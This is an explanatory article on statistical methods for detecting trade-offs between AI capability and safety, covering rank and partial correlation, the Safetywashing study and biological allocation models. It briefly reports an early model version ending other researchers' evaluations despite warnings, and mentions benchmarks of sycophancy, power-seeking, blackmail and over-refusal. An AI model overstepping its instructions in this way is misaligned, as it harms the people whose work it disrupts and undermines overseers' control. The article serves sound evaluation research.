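# Detecting trade-offs between capability and safety when many model traits are measured together

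## What a trade-off is and what a correlation between benchmarks shows

AI developers and outside evaluators test new models for capability and safety. Capability tests measure whether a model can write working code, solve a mathematics problem or pass an exam. Safety tests measure whether it will help a stranger build a weapon, say false things to please its user, or do damage while carrying out a task. Many people suspect that a more capable model may be less safe, and that making a model safer may reduce its capability. The usual way to check is to score a set of models on both and correlate the scores.

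Safety scores can rise with capability scores across existing models even if safety work made each model less capable. Different teams built these models with different budgets, and if well-funded teams can do more work on both safety and capability, both scores will rise together. To identify a trade-off, a developer needs to know how capable its model would have been if the same team, with the same money and data, had worked less on safety. The correlation doesn't measure this because nobody built that model.

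The safety score may also partly measure capability. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examined language models that write plans for robots, and treated each model's safety rate as the product of feasibility (whether a robot can carry out the plan) and safety intention (how safely the model constructed it). Feasibility rose from 0.5% for Llama-3.2-3B to 52.5% for Llama-3.1-405B, which is more than a hundred times larger, while safety intention rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The resulting safety rate is about 0.2% for the small model and 27% for the large one. If safety intention had not changed, the large model's safety rate would still have been 22%, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from better planning.

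A real gain in safe behaviour can also come with more danger. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release so far, meaning the one that behaved most as intended, but added that its skill in software and cybersecurity made it more capable of working around restrictions. The model's lapses had become rarer, but each could do more harm. In the system card, quoted in the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

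### Traits, profiles and panels

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A trait is a measurable property of a model, such as reasoning skill or readiness to refuse. Benchmarks are meant to measure traits but don't always succeed, as the robot plans show. A model's profile is its scores on all the traits under study, kept separate rather than averaged. A panel is the set of models that take the same tests.

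Developers already treat safety as more than one trait. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) sorts safety-relevant behaviour into malicious use and loss of control. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The model scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety, and did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in its alignment assessment. Averaging these results into a single safety score would have hidden the differences between them.

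Four safety traits come up often. One is refusal, which means declining requests for harmful help. Testers measure it by sending a model harmful requests, often inside a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's training), and counting how many it declines.

Over-refusal is declining harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that declined everything would get a perfect refusal score and the worst possible over-refusal score, so neither score is very informative without the other.

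Truthfulness is how reliably a model states what is true and avoids stating what is false, even when the user would prefer the false answer. Knowing more helps a model be truthful, so truthfulness is more closely related to capability than refusal is. Sycophancy is a narrower, related trait. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Safetywashing* by measuring how far a model repeats back the answer its user favours.

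A misaligned action is something a model does while working on a task that its users or developers did not want and that lack of skill alone does not explain. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a researcher who asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation running on a server. The model ended everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. A refusal test would not have caught this because nobody had asked the model for anything harmful.

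### Rank correlation by hand

Benchmarks come in different units, and ten points on one may be worth two on another. Evaluators therefore often compare orderings instead of raw scores, using Spearman's rank correlation. It runs from -1, when two tests put the models in exactly opposite orders, to +1, when the orders are identical. Take five invented models, ranked from lowest (1) to highest (5) on each test:

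| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 60 | 1 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| B | 61 | 55 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 71 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 78 | 80 | 4 | 5 | -1 | 1 |
| E | 85 | 74 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With *n* models and rank differences *d*, Appalachian State University's *The Rank Correlation coefficient* gives the formula

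$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which here is 1 - (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8. That looks like a strong link. But if model B had scored 82 for safety instead of 55, the squared differences would add up to 14 and the correlation would drop to 0.3. One model out of five can do that.

Some safety tests count failures, such as the share of attacks that succeed, so the evaluator has to reverse those scores before a positive correlation means that more capable models tend to be safer. The short formula assumes no ties, but ties are common in safety testing. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, 11 of 22 models refused every request on one jailbreak test. When models tie, the evaluator gives each of them the average of their ranks and computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks.

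### Holding a third thing fixed

Partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two traits among models that are alike in some third respect. Penn State's *Multivariate Conditional Distribution and Partial Correlation*, a statistics lesson, uses the example of blood pressure and cholesterol. Both may be related to age, so the useful question is whether they still go together among people of the same age. For traits *j* and *k*, with *i* held fixed, the formula is

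$$r_{jk.i} = \frac{r_{jk} - r_{ij}\,r_{ik}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ij}^2)(1-r_{ik}^2)}}$$

The numerator is the correlation between the two traits minus the part that their shared link to *i* would produce by itself. The denominator rescales the result to stay between -1 and +1.

Now give the five invented models release dates. A is the oldest, followed by B, C, E and then D. Release order has a rank correlation of 0.9 with capability and 0.9 with safety. Put those into the formula with the original 0.8 and the top line is 0.8 - 0.81, the bottom line is 0.19, and the partial correlation is -0.05. The strong link has gone. In this panel, newer models are abler and newer models are safer, and nothing suggests that ability and safety have any further connection. (Five models could not establish this, of course. The arithmetic is the point.)

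Penn State advises comparing the partial correlation with the ordinary one. If the two are about equal, the third variable does not explain the link. If the partial correlation is nearer to zero, the third variable may explain some or all of it. If it is farther from zero, the third variable was masking a relationship, which Penn State calls rare. The sign can also flip from positive to negative, which is the pattern to look for when searching for a hidden trade-off. For example, if the correlation between capability and safety had been 0.7, and each still had a correlation of 0.9 with release order, the partial correlation would have been -0.58.

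A correlation can disappear just as completely in real data. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages and compared their accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test with the success rate of attacks on them. Over the 100 pairs of model and language, the correlation was -0.47, so higher accuracy went with fewer successful attacks. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average, a method similar to partial correlation, brought it to -0.03. When a model does unusually well in a given language, it is no harder to attack in that language. This finding applies only within models, because subtracting the model averages also removes any effect of differences in general ability between models.

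### "Cannot" and "does not"

Biologists face the same problem with animals, and their definitions are useful here. In *Trade-offs (and constraints) in organismal biology*, Garland, Downs and Ives describe the simplest trade-off as a case in which one trait cannot increase without a decrease in another. They emphasize "cannot", as distinct from "does not". A trade-off is the mechanism that forces one trait down when the other goes up. Such a mechanism may produce a negative correlation, but other things can produce one too.

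No known lizard species has leg muscles made up mostly of slow-twitch fibres, which tire slowly. Garland and colleagues know of no fundamental reason why such a lizard could not exist; perhaps evolution never favoured one. Similarly, a panel may contain no model that is both excellent at hacking tasks and very hard to jailbreak. Such a model may be impossible, or perhaps no developer has tried to make one or had the time.

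For AI models, a trade-off is a constraint that prevents one trait from improving without worsening another when other things are held fixed. Other things must be held fixed because a developer who doubles the training budget may improve both traits without removing the constraint. The constraint may also have no effect. Garland and colleagues point out that a limited resource forces a choice only on an animal that is using all of it. If there are twelve hours of daylight, an animal that meets its needs in far less time can forage longer without giving anything up.

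The definition also changes how one should read a partial correlation. Garland and colleagues simulated 40 animals in which a larger share of fast-twitch muscle fibre raised sprint speed and lowered endurance. Speed and endurance had a correlation of -0.636, but with fibre share held fixed it was -0.015, indistinguishable from zero. The trade-off still exists, because fibre share is the mechanism that produces it, and holding fibre share fixed removes the evidence of it. In the invented panel, release date was a nuisance that made two traits rise together, so removing its effect was sensible. An analyst can't tell a nuisance from a mechanism by formula alone and needs some knowledge of how the traits come about.

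Garland and colleagues list six sources of trade-offs:

- Allocation constraints: a limited resource, such as energy, time or space, has to cover several uses. A turtle can lay larger eggs or more of them.
- Functional conflicts: a feature that helps with one task hinders another, as with muscle built for speed or for stamina.
- Shared biochemical pathways: one molecule acts on several traits at once. High testosterone can increase muscle mass and reduce paternal care.
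- Antagonistic pleiotropy: a gene variant improves one component of an animal's reproductive success and harms another. The biologists regard this less as a separate source than as the genetic level at which the others appear.
- Ecological circumstances: the surroundings create the conflict. Time spent foraging costs survival only where there are predators.
- Sexual selection: a trait such as the peacock's tail wins mates and handicaps its owner.

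Sexual selection has no obvious counterpart in AI, but several of the others do. Training compute and expert-written examples are limited resources. An agent that must finish its task and also stop to ask permission faces a conflict of functions. Like foraging, an agent's habit of skipping checks may be harmful only in some environments, in this case those where the agent can break something valuable.

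Refusal is the clearest example of one cause with opposite effects. Consider a model that scores how suspicious each request is and declines any request that scores above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the model decline more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and raising it reduces both. If the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones stays the same, its developer cannot improve refusal without worsening over-refusal. A model that is better at telling them apart can do better on both, but its developer still faces the same trade-off when choosing a cut-off.

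### Three claims that need different evidence

People arguing about capability and safety tend to conflate three claims: that more capable models are less safe, that a particular safety method makes models less capable, and that two safety traits conflict. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Testing whether more capable models are less safe requires comparing different models. The correlation between capability and safety scores does this, and Ren and colleagues interpret a negative value as meaning that more capable models are less safe. Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences between teams. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the average harm score, where higher means safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61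 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on safety. A drop of 0.09 between two models is far too small to show that capability erodes safety, but both pairs cast doubt on the idea that safety automatically improves with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* also casts doubt on this idea, finding that correlations within organisations vary in sign and average near zero.

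Testing whether a safety method lowers a model's ability requires comparing the same model with and without the method. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared LoRA, a low-compute way of training a model further by adjusting a small number of added weights, with SafeLoRA, a variant meant to preserve safety during that training. SafeLoRA made both Llama models safer but less accurate on all four training datasets. The Qwen models behaved differently, and on one science dataset SafeLoRA made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model both less safe and less accurate. The Llama results therefore show a trade-off from applying a particular method to particular models, not a general trade-off between safety and ability. A correlation across a panel of models could not have revealed this trade-off, because a panel doesn't include a version of each model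 without the method for comparison.

Detecting a conflict between two safety traits requires scores on both traits from the same models, and capability matters only as something to hold fixed. The best evidence again comes from changing a single model, for example by raising its refusal rate and measuring how over-refusal, truthfulness and misaligned action change. A developer who has averaged these traits into one safety score cannot run this test, because if refusal improves by ten points and over-refusal worsens by ten, the average stays the same.

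## Testing one safety score against one capability score

Ren and colleagues set out the usual form of the two-score test in 2024. They were concerned about "safetywashing", their word for presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. If a safety benchmark mostly measures capability, a developer can train a larger model, see the safety score rise and announce that the model is safer. They proposed calculating how closely each safety benchmark's scores correlate with general capability across a panel of models.

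### Turning many ability tests into one score

The procedure starts with a matrix *B* that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. To put the benchmarks on one scale, the analyst subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This gives a matrix *Z* whose columns each have mean 0 and variance 1.

The columns still need weights. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the set of weights *w*, with squares adding up to 1, that spreads the models out as much as possible:

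$$w = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \operatorname{Var}(Zw), \qquad \text{capability score}_i = \sum_j z_{ij}\,w_j$$

The weighted sum is the first principal component. When scores on all the tests tend to rise and fall together, it measures whatever they have in common.

Suppose the five invented models from the last section take three ability tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | General knowledge | Capability score |
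|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 70 | -1.82 |
| B | 30 | 45 | 62 | -1.06 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 74 | -0.14 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 66 | 0.62 |
| E | 60 | 55 | 78 | 2.40 |

The scores in each column are evenly spaced, so after standardising they become -1.414, -0.707, 0, 0.707 and 1.414 in some order. Mathematics and coding have a correlation of 0.9, but general knowledge has a correlation of only 0.5 with mathematics and 0.2 with coding. PCA's first component therefore gives mathematics a weight of 0.675, coding 0.614 and general knowledge 0.410. Model A's score on this component is 0.675 × (-1.414) + 0.614 × (-1.414) + 0.410 × 0, or -1.82. The component accounts for 71% of the variance in the three tests.

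A plain average of the standardised scores would put these models in the same order. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren et al., 2024), a forum post presenting the study, asked why it hadn't used an average. Adam Khoja, a co-author who posts as adamk, replied that PCA gives more weight to the benchmarks that separate models better, but that he suspected averaging would give very similar results.

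The last step is to take Spearman's rank correlation with each safety score, after reversing those that count failures:

$$\text{capabilities correlation} = \rho(\text{capability score},\ \text{safety score})$$

With the safety scores from the last section, the five models again give 0.8.

### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues ran this procedure on 26 chat models and separately on 27 base models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions and often to refuse harmful requests. All of these models had openly available weights, and they ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. Twelve benchmarks went into the capability score, among them school mathematics, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance for chat models and 78.3% for base models. (The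 rest could be noise, or it could contain further factors.)

The standard for a high correlation came from the capability benchmarks, which had an average pairwise correlation of 0.675 for chat models. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with the capability score is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Correlations below 0.40 counted as low.

About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. These are some of the results, with every score turned so that higher means safer:

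| Trait | Test | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Lack of bias, answer given in the text | BBQ Disambiguated | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Lack of bias, answer not given | BBQ Ambiguous | -0.37 | 0.31 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | -0.32 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | -0.31 | -0.79 |
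| Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | HarmBench | -0.43 | -0.79 |
| Not seeking power | MACHIAVELLI | -0.46 | -0.54 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Model-written questions | -0.67 | -0.66 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge | WMDP | -0.89 | -0.91 |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. MACHIAVELLI puts the model in text adventure games and records, among other things, how much power it seeks. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and a model's safety score rises with the number it gets wrong.

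Across the same 26 chat models, the correlation between capability and safety ranges from 0.82 to -0.89, depending on the safety test. Ren and colleagues used this to argue that intuition is a poor guide to which tests actually measure safety, and they recommended that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability.

### High correlations

Ren and colleagues take a high correlation to mean that a benchmark probably measures capability and not a distinct safety trait. Their most convincing case is one where algebra explains the correlation. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* the share of its answers that are right at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

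$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{E\left[(p-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\left[p(1-p)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The second part of the Brier score doesn't measure calibration, and it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that always reports 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better Brier score of 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a broad knowledge exam. The correlation was 0.20 for the square root of the calibration part alone.

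BBQ, a test of social bias, has two halves whose scores correlate with capability in opposite directions. In the ambiguous half, which is meant to catch bias, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. Scores on this half have a correlation of -0.37 with capability. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so reading comprehension is enough, and the correlation is 0.77. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind had nonetheless reported this second half as a safety result.

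How answers are scored matters as much as which questions are asked. For chat models, multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.81 with capability. When the models wrote their own answers and a judge model marked only whether these were true, the correlation fell to 0.33. A model can do well on that measure by answering "I have no comment". When answers also had to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73. An evaluator who says that "truthfulness" rises with capability therefore needs to say which measure they mean.

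Most high correlations have no known algebraic explanation and could have other causes. A commenter on the forum post, shash42, suggested release date, because developers of later models have more safety research to draw on. Release date also explained the link in the last section's invented panel. The commenter also said that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation just by adding models with more safety training to the panel.

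Khoja conceded most of this. He agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal or intrinsic connection, and said that they depend on both the ability benchmarks and the models chosen. In the toy panel, for example, measuring capability by general knowledge alone lowers its correlation with safety from 0.8 to 0.4 for the same models. Khoja defended the correlations as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made most sense among models built with similar techniques.

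That is a reasonable defence, but it concerns forecasting. If truthfulness scores have risen with capability for several years, they may well keep rising, and a safety researcher might do better to work on something else. That doesn't mean there is no trade-off between truthfulness and capability. In the study's own results, calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so the training that made the models more useful seems to have made them worse at judging their own certainty. The correlation between calibration and accuracy was low in both groups and did not reveal this. If a training method makes every model in a panel worse by the same amount, the models stay in the same order and the rank correlation doesn't change.

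### Low and negative correlations

Ren and colleagues read a low correlation as a sign that the benchmark measures something distinct from general ability. They add that a low correlation is little help in judging whether the benchmark is good. A test with random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

Chance is also a problem at this sample size. With 26 models, a rank correlation must be above about 0.39 or below about -0.39 to be significant at the 5% level. That threshold assumes the models are independent, but eight of the 26 chat models belonged to one family, Qwen-1.5. CrowS-Pairs has a correlation with capability of 0.29 for chat models and -0.32 for base models, and BBQ Ambiguous has the opposite signs. Neither pair of correlations is much evidence that chat training reverses the effect of capability on bias.

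Negative values look like trade-offs. Ren and colleagues read them to mean that more capable models are less safe, which is a fair description of the panel if the test measures safety. But a negative value is weak evidence of a trade-off, because at least three different things can produce one.

A negative correlation can come from a scoring rule that counts knowledge as a lack of safety. The WMDP result of -0.89 is the strongest negative correlation in the table and the least surprising. A model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology, and its safety score is the share of questions it gets wrong. In the toy panel, subtracting each model's general-knowledge score from 100 and calling the result "safety" gives a correlation of -0.5 with the capability score. This "safety" score is only the knowledge score reversed, so the correlation doesn't show a conflict between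 two traits. Ren and colleagues call the negative correlation for such tests obvious.

A more knowledgeable model could still do more harm if misused. But a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or use unlearning to remove its dangerous knowledge. The commenter shash42 noted that if developers of the most capable models did this routinely, the correlation could turn positive.

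The jailbreak results probably have a similar explanation, at least in part. An attack can fail because the model refuses or because it is too weak to write anything harmful and coherent. Base models have had no refusal training, so weakness is likely the main reason attacks on them fail. The correlation for human-written jailbreaks is -0.79 for base models but only -0.31 for chat models, which can refuse. The test and the attacks are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the models.

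A shared cause can also push two scores in opposite directions. If the developers with the most computing power also trained their models hardest to please users, their models would be both more capable and more sycophantic, even if neither trait affected the other. Sycophancy's correlation with capability is almost the same in base models as in chat models, so training chat models to please users can't be the whole explanation. A model also has to work out what the user believes before it can agree, and a weak model may fail at that. Part of the -0.67 correlation may therefore arise because this test, too, penalizes skill.

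The remaining possibility is a real trade-off. The correlations don't rule this out for sycophancy or power-seeking, but they are also consistent with the alternatives.

### Why later studies point in different directions

The 2024 panel covers older models, and studies of newer ones have not found a consistent sign for the correlation between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined AI agents are to do unsafe things in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, found a correlation of only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but much safer than most models that ranked above it in capability. In the 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?*, capability correlated at 0.60 with task success and at -0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

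In the first of these comparisons, *PropensityBench* measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Ren and colleagues had used the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a safety benchmark because it measures alignment with human preferences. They found a correlation of 0.62 with capability and concluded that it was unsuitable as a safety benchmark. There is little reason to expect the two studies to agree on how safety relates to capability, since they used the same rating to measure different things.

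Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the most pessimistic results. It tested 18 models from seven developers and plotted their safety scores against their capability scores for each kind of risk. The plots repeatedly showed lower safety scores for many of the most capable models. On hacking, the report concluded that models face "an inherent trade-off" between capability and safety.

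The hacking score doesn't support that conclusion, because the plot relates one kind of ability to another. Shanghai AI Lab gave each model 40 professional-level hacking challenges from a benchmark called CyBench and defined its safety score as 1 minus its success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 25% and scored 0.75, while Llama-3.1-8B solved none and scored a perfect 1. Half of the capability score came from tests of cybersecurity knowledge, which makes a negative relationship even more likely. The plot is still useful for showing, for example, that models with capability scores below 0.4 posed almost no hacking risk.

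The persuasion score has the same problem. Shanghai AI Lab told models to change people's minds on topics such as nuclear power, in conversations with 8,913 participants, and calculated the safety score by subtracting the success rate from 1. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 63.1% of the time and Qwen-2.5-72B 41.1%, so Claude 4 Sonnet gets the lower safety score because it is more persuasive.

For dangerous biology, Shanghai AI Lab averaged four numbers: the error rates on two knowledge tests and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. Consider two models from its table:

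| Model | Average error rate on hazardous knowledge | Average refusal rate | Combined safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% | 87.0% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini | 10.7% | 87.4% | 49.0% |

The two models refuse equally often, so the whole gap of nearly 15 points in the combined score comes from o4-mini's higher knowledge score. Shanghai AI Lab also plotted knowledge and refusal separately, and suggested from that plot that the two may be independent. Some models with very high knowledge scores refused most harmful requests, while others answered most of them.

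The published tables allow a more direct test of how far the choice of safety score decides the answer. They cover 21 configurations, because three of the models appear both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Ranking all 21 by their results on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and correlating that order with four different safety scores gives:

| Safety score | Rank correlation with MMLU-Pro |
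|---|---|
| Failure rate on hacking challenges | -0.84 |
| Error rate on WMDP biology questions | -0.72 |
| Honesty under pressure | 0.10 |
| Refusal rate on harmful biology requests | 0.19 |

The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure to lie still gives the answer it gave when asked neutrally, so it doesn't penalise a model for being wrong. The two scores that subtract ability have a strong negative correlation with it. For the two scores that measure behaviour, the correlation is so close to zero that, with this few models, the true value could be zero.

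The 2024 and 2025 studies disagree much less than their headline findings suggest. Both find a strong negative relationship between capability and safety on tests of hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues also included tests that reward knowledge, such as ETHICS and TruthfulQA, which supply most of their high positive values. Shanghai AI Lab relied more heavily on tests that penalise knowledge. The 2025 panel also differs in including proprietary models and models trained to reason at length, but the choice of tests alone is enough to reverse the sign of the relationship.

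The three models tested both with and without reasoning come closer to showing a real trade-off, because each model is compared with itself. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen-3-32B's MMLU-Pro score from 69.3% to 78.0% and cut its refusal rate on one set of harmful biology questions from 79.1% to 35.7%. Qwen-3-8B changed in the same direction, though its refusal rate fell less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's MMLU-Pro score also rose slightly, but its refusal rate stayed at 89.9% on those questions and rose from 67.9% to 95.6% on the other, subtler set of requests. Reasoning seems to have made the Qwen models less safe in this respect, but the Claude result suggests that this trade-off is avoidable.

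## Why a real trade-off can leave every correlation positive

Rich people tend to have both bigger houses and more expensive cars, even though money spent on a house can't also be spent on a car. *What is the meta-analytic evidence for life-history trade-offs at the genetic level?* (Chang, Moiron and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to explain why biologists so often fail to find the trade-offs they expect in animals. Breeding uses energy that the body also needs for upkeep, but an animal that finds more food can do more of both.

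AI developers with more computing power, better data and more skilled staff can likewise improve capability and safety together. In 1986 the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong published a simple model of two traits that share a budget, which we can use to calculate how unequal budgets must be to hide a trade-off completely.

### A budget split two ways

Suppose each developer has an amount *R* of some resource, puts a share *p* into trait A and puts the rest into trait B. The traits are simply the amounts they receive:

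$$A = pR, \qquad B = (1-p)R$$

Biologists call this the Y model because a diagram of it has one stem and two branches. For any given *R*, each extra unit of A reduces B by exactly one unit. This is a trade-off in the strict sense, because A and B cannot both increase while *R* stays fixed.

One developer has 8 units and puts 55% into A, which gives 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B. Another has 12 units and puts 45% into A, which gives 5.4 for A and 6.6 for B. The developer with more units scores higher on both traits, even though neither developer can raise one trait without lowering the other.

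For a whole panel, let *R* have mean *M* and variance *V*, and let *p* have mean *m* and variance *v*. The model assumes that *p* is independent of *R*, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. That gives

$$E[AB] = E[p(1-p)]\,E[R^2] = (m - m^2 - v)(M^2 + V)$$

$$E[A]\,E[B] = m(1-m)M^2$$

and subtracting the second line from the first gives the covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,B) = m(1-m)V - v(M^2 + V)$$

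The positive term comes from differences in budget, which push both traits up or down together. The negative term comes from differences in how developers split the budget. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations of A and B. When the average split is even, both traits have variance *V*/4 + *v*(*M*² + *V*).

Take an average budget of 10, an average share of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the share. Only the spread of budgets differs between these two panels:

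| | Unequal budgets | Similar budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of *R* | 2 | 0.5 |
| Part from budgets, *m*(1-*m*)*V* | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Part from shares, *v*(*M*² + *V*) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Covariance | 0.74 | -0.19 |
| Variance of each trait | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| Correlation | +0.59 | -0.60 |

The trade-off is exact in both panels, and developers' splits vary by the same amount. The correlation changes sign only because budgets vary more in one panel. The change happens when the standard deviation of *R* is about 1, or 10% of the average budget. The shares have the same relative spread (0.05 is 10% of 0.5).

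When budgets are very unequal, the correlation is positive almost regardless of how developers split them. If the standard deviation of *R* equaled its mean and shares averaged 50%, the correlation would be negative only if the standard deviation of the shares exceeded 35 percentage points.

An analyst who could measure *R* exactly would find the trade-off, because the partial correlation between A and B with *R* held fixed is -1 in both panels. A slightly inaccurate measure is much less useful. In the panel with unequal budgets, suppose the analyst has a stand-in that correlates 0.9 with *R* and has errors unrelated to either trait. Holding the stand-in fixed gives a partial correlation of only -0.16. If the stand-in's correlation with *R* drops to 0.86, the partial correlation is zero, and below that it is positive.

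### What the budget is for an AI model

For an AI model, *R* stands for the computing power, data and skill that its developer can put into it. Computing power fits best, because chip time used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, can't also be used for safety training. Computing budgets also differ enormously. The largest model in Ren and colleagues' panel was hundreds of times the size of the smallest, and larger models generally take more computing power to train. If shares are independent of budgets, such a panel should show a positive correlation between any two traits that compete for computing power, so finding one is very little evidence that they don't compete.

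Data and skill fit less well, because using them for one trait doesn't use them up. A cleaner dataset may make a model better at mathematics and also more truthful. An engineer who finds a better training method can apply it to every trait. Improvements like these raise *R* in a loose sense, but nobody has to divide them between traits.

Two traits may also draw on different resources. Asplen (2020), in *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects*, gives the example of parasitoid wasps. The adults fuel their flight mainly with sugar from nectar, but their eggs need fats that they must store as larvae, so flying further need not mean laying fewer eggs. Similarly, a model's knowledge of chemistry depends mostly on pretraining, while its refusals may depend on a fairly small set of expert-written examples. If safety training uses 1% of the computing budget, doubling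 it would take little away from anything else.

Even then the traits could conflict, because training for one may change the same parts of the model that the other depends on. The Y model can describe some of these conflicts too. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* (Beckerman, de Roij and colleagues, 2013) applies it to a hormone pathway in insects and crustaceans. The paper proposes that the pathway forks near its end, with one branch making material for the outer shell and the other making material for the gut lining. Differences between animals before the fork should make both defences stronger or weaker together, while differences at the fork should make one stronger and the other weaker.

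Refusal works in much the same way. A model that is better able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones can refuse more of the harmful ones and answer more of the harmless ones. The trade-off comes from its cut-off for declining, since a stricter cut-off makes it refuse more of both. If a panel's models differ a lot in that ability and only a little in their cut-offs, the ones that refuse the most harmful requests will also answer the most harmless ones, which hides the trade-off.

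Finally, benchmark scores aren't amounts of resource. An AI model that already gets 98% on a test can gain at most two points from more training, and the Y model has no such ceiling. The numbers above show that masking is possible and what it depends on, but we can't use them to predict the correlation in a real panel.

### Budgets shared among more than two traits

A trade-off can be masked even when all organisms have equal budgets. Worley, Houle and Barrett (2003), in *Consequences of Hierarchical Allocation for the Evolution of Life-History Traits*, modelled organisms that divide their resources in stages. A plant first divides its energy between growth and reproduction, then divides the reproductive part between male and female functions. If plants differ more in the first division than in the second, male and female functions will be positively correlated, because plants that put more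 energy into reproduction have more for both.

In this example, every developer has a budget of exactly 10 units to divide between pretraining and safety training. Safety training gets half on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Developers then split the safety money between truthfulness and refusal, also evenly on average but with a standard deviation of only 5 points. Truthfulness and refusal will have a correlation of +0.59, the same as in the panel with unequal budgets. The trait that pretraining pays for will have a correlation of about -0.89 with each of them. An evaluator who tested only truthfulness and refusal would conclude that they support each other, even though they compete for the same money.

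Dividing a budget among many traits at once has a different effect. Suppose *k* traits share a fixed total, all have the same variance *s*², and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The total never varies, so

$$ks^2 + k(k-1)rs^2 = 0, \qquad r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With two traits this is -1, which nobody could miss. With more traits, each pair has a weaker correlation, because an increase in one trait takes only a little from each of the others. The number of models needed to detect a correlation *r* is roughly

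$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{atanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

where the two numbers in the numerator correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. Atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes the sampling error of a correlation nearly the same whatever its size.

| Traits sharing the budget | Correlation of each pair | Models needed |
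|---|---|---|
| 3 | -0.50 | 29 |
| 5 | -0.25 | 123 |
| 11 | -0.10 | 782 |

Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models would be slightly too few to detect the trade-off even with three traits. With eleven traits, hardly any realistic set of models would be large enough, even though the budget is fixed and the trade-off is exact.

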